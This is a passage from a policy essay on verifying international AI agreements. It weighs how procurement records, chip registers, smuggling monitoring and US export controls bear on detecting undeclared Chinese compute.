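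Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence, from mildest to most severe: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of declared clusters, and partial penalties. Here, China could register the 3,200 servers and accept a focused investigation of the rest. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that small-scale smuggling calls for a weaker response than an illegal training run.

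Restraint is especially important under the draft because it permits a state with "credible evidence" of a forbidden AI project to seize chips or destroy them by force, as a last resort. An invoice from Kuala Lumpur should never count as credible evidence by itself. If China had refused all access, the body could have found it in breach of its duty to cooperate, but the refusal would not have shown where the servers were.

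### Where recent proposals place procurement evidence

None of the main proposals would judge a state on purchase records alone, but they give them different amounts of work.

| Proposal | Role of procurement evidence | Cooperation it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Customs data and financial intelligence are two of five methods that need no access | None from the suspected state for these methods; inspections need its consent |
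| Scher and Thiergart | Tracking chips from the factory carries most of the weight | Strong political will, and access to factories and data centres |
| Baker and colleagues | National intelligence is one of six layers; financial audits and suppliers' information are supplements | None for intelligence; a great deal for most of the other layers |
| Scher, Abecassis and colleagues | Sales records and black-market monitoring help to complete a chip register | The United States and China lead the agreement, and nearly all other states join |

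Wasil and colleagues write that a surge in chip imports far beyond what a region's declared data centres need would indicate non-compliance. That claim is too strong, because a surge could have innocent explanations, just as the gap in server trade between Malaysia and China could. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a state could evade customs analysis by making its own chips or using older ones, and could evade financial monitoring by buying through shell companies.

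Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat securing the supply chain as the main task in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors would count chips as they leave the factory, keep a register of owners and locations, and make sure no chips leave the monitored system. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres is "unlikely to be the load-bearing part" of verification. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, and around 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10. Twenty such clusters could train a model together, much as one cluster of 100,000 would. Even if splitting the work made training 30 per cent more expensive, a government could afford it. Scher and Thiergart expect searches to work better for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

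That argument is weaker for chips made before tracking begins, because nobody registered them when they left the factory. Inspectors would have to trace them through old invoices, customs files and bank records, so these records would probably be most valuable in the first year or two of an agreement.

Baker and colleagues divide the work similarly. They would check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and they treat financial audits as only supplementary because companies can forge documents. They count national intelligence as a full layer of verification, since agencies can look for every kind of violation and need no permission. But they warn that its effectiveness is unclear and that other countries would find the intelligence hard to verify. The case of the 5,000 servers illustrates the second problem, because the most informative evidence was a message that nobody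 outside the US government had read.

The 2025 draft has the most detailed plan for monitoring the illegal trade. Investigators would watch smuggling networks, informal resale and the repair trade, because Nvidia won't service smuggled chips and their owners must get them fixed elsewhere. Scher and colleagues rate this monitoring as very useful for checking other countries' clusters of 16 to 10,000 H100e. They do not rely on it for clusters of 100,000, which are easier to find using satellites and electricity records. They also recommend sting operations, but only within a country's own borders, because running them in another country would violate its sovereignty. They acknowledge that no government currently has the political will to adopt the treaty.

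### When the inspector also enforces export controls

The most serious objection to this use of procurement evidence is that the agencies collecting it, BIS and the FBI, trace chips to China in order to stop the sales and prosecute the sellers. A company in Hangzhou that explained its purchases to an American inspector might get its supplier arrested and itself blacklisted, so it has a good reason to hide them even if it would gladly comply with a compute limit.

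As long as the export controls apply, secrecy is weak evidence that a buyer wants to evade a compute limit. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of buyers who want to evade the limit use front companies, and so do 80 per cent of ordinary buyers, because they cannot get a licence for B200s. Discovering a front company then multiplies the odds that the buyer wants to evade the limit by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. If ordinary buyers could order openly and only 5 per cent still used front companies, the same discovery would multiply the odds by 18.

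China already describes the controls as economic coercion. In December 2022 it challenged them at the World Trade Organization, and its commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and threatening global supply chains. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials who suspect that a commercial chip contains a backdoor for the American government are unlikely to trust an American inspector who wants to test one.

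Some of the proposals would reinforce that suspicion, because a Chinese reader could fairly conclude from them that verification is meant to keep China behind. Scher and Thiergart write that export controls can make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, and that international cooperation may be unnecessary if strong controls and cybersecurity preserve the American lead. Baker and colleagues mention export controls as a way to keep hardware in cooperative states.

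American and Soviet negotiators agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites, and the 2025 draft borrows that rule. But intelligence about chip purchases regularly leads to seizures, whereas satellite photographs of missile silos did not cut off the supply of missile parts.

The best reply is to make honest purchases legal and visible. Under the draft, states in the agreement could buy chips from one another with a presumption of approval, as long as the technical body tracked the transfer. The Chengdu developer could order its 512 B200s in its own name for delivery to its own data centre. A front company would then be much better evidence of wrongdoing, because an ordinary buyer would no longer need one. Baker and colleagues argue similarly that checking how buyers use exported chips could replace broad bans and earn American companies more revenue.

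But this would require the United States to give up most of its controls on chip sales to China, which Congress was trying to tighten in December 2026. The draft would leave China dependent on American consent for chipmaking machines, because the executive council must approve their transfer by consensus. It also restricts research into better chips and manufacturing methods. China would gain open access to Nvidia's products but would have to slow Huawei's efforts to replace them, and it might well refuse.

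A register would also need rules on how the inspecting governments may use its entries. IAEA staff must keep commercial secrets, but under the draft the US government would receive every entry directly. The text doesn't bar it from passing a supplier's name to prosecutors. The governments could agree not to use declarations in export-control cases, and offer an amnesty for chips that owners declare within the first 120 days. Otherwise, anyone in China holding smuggled chips would be safer leaving them off the register.
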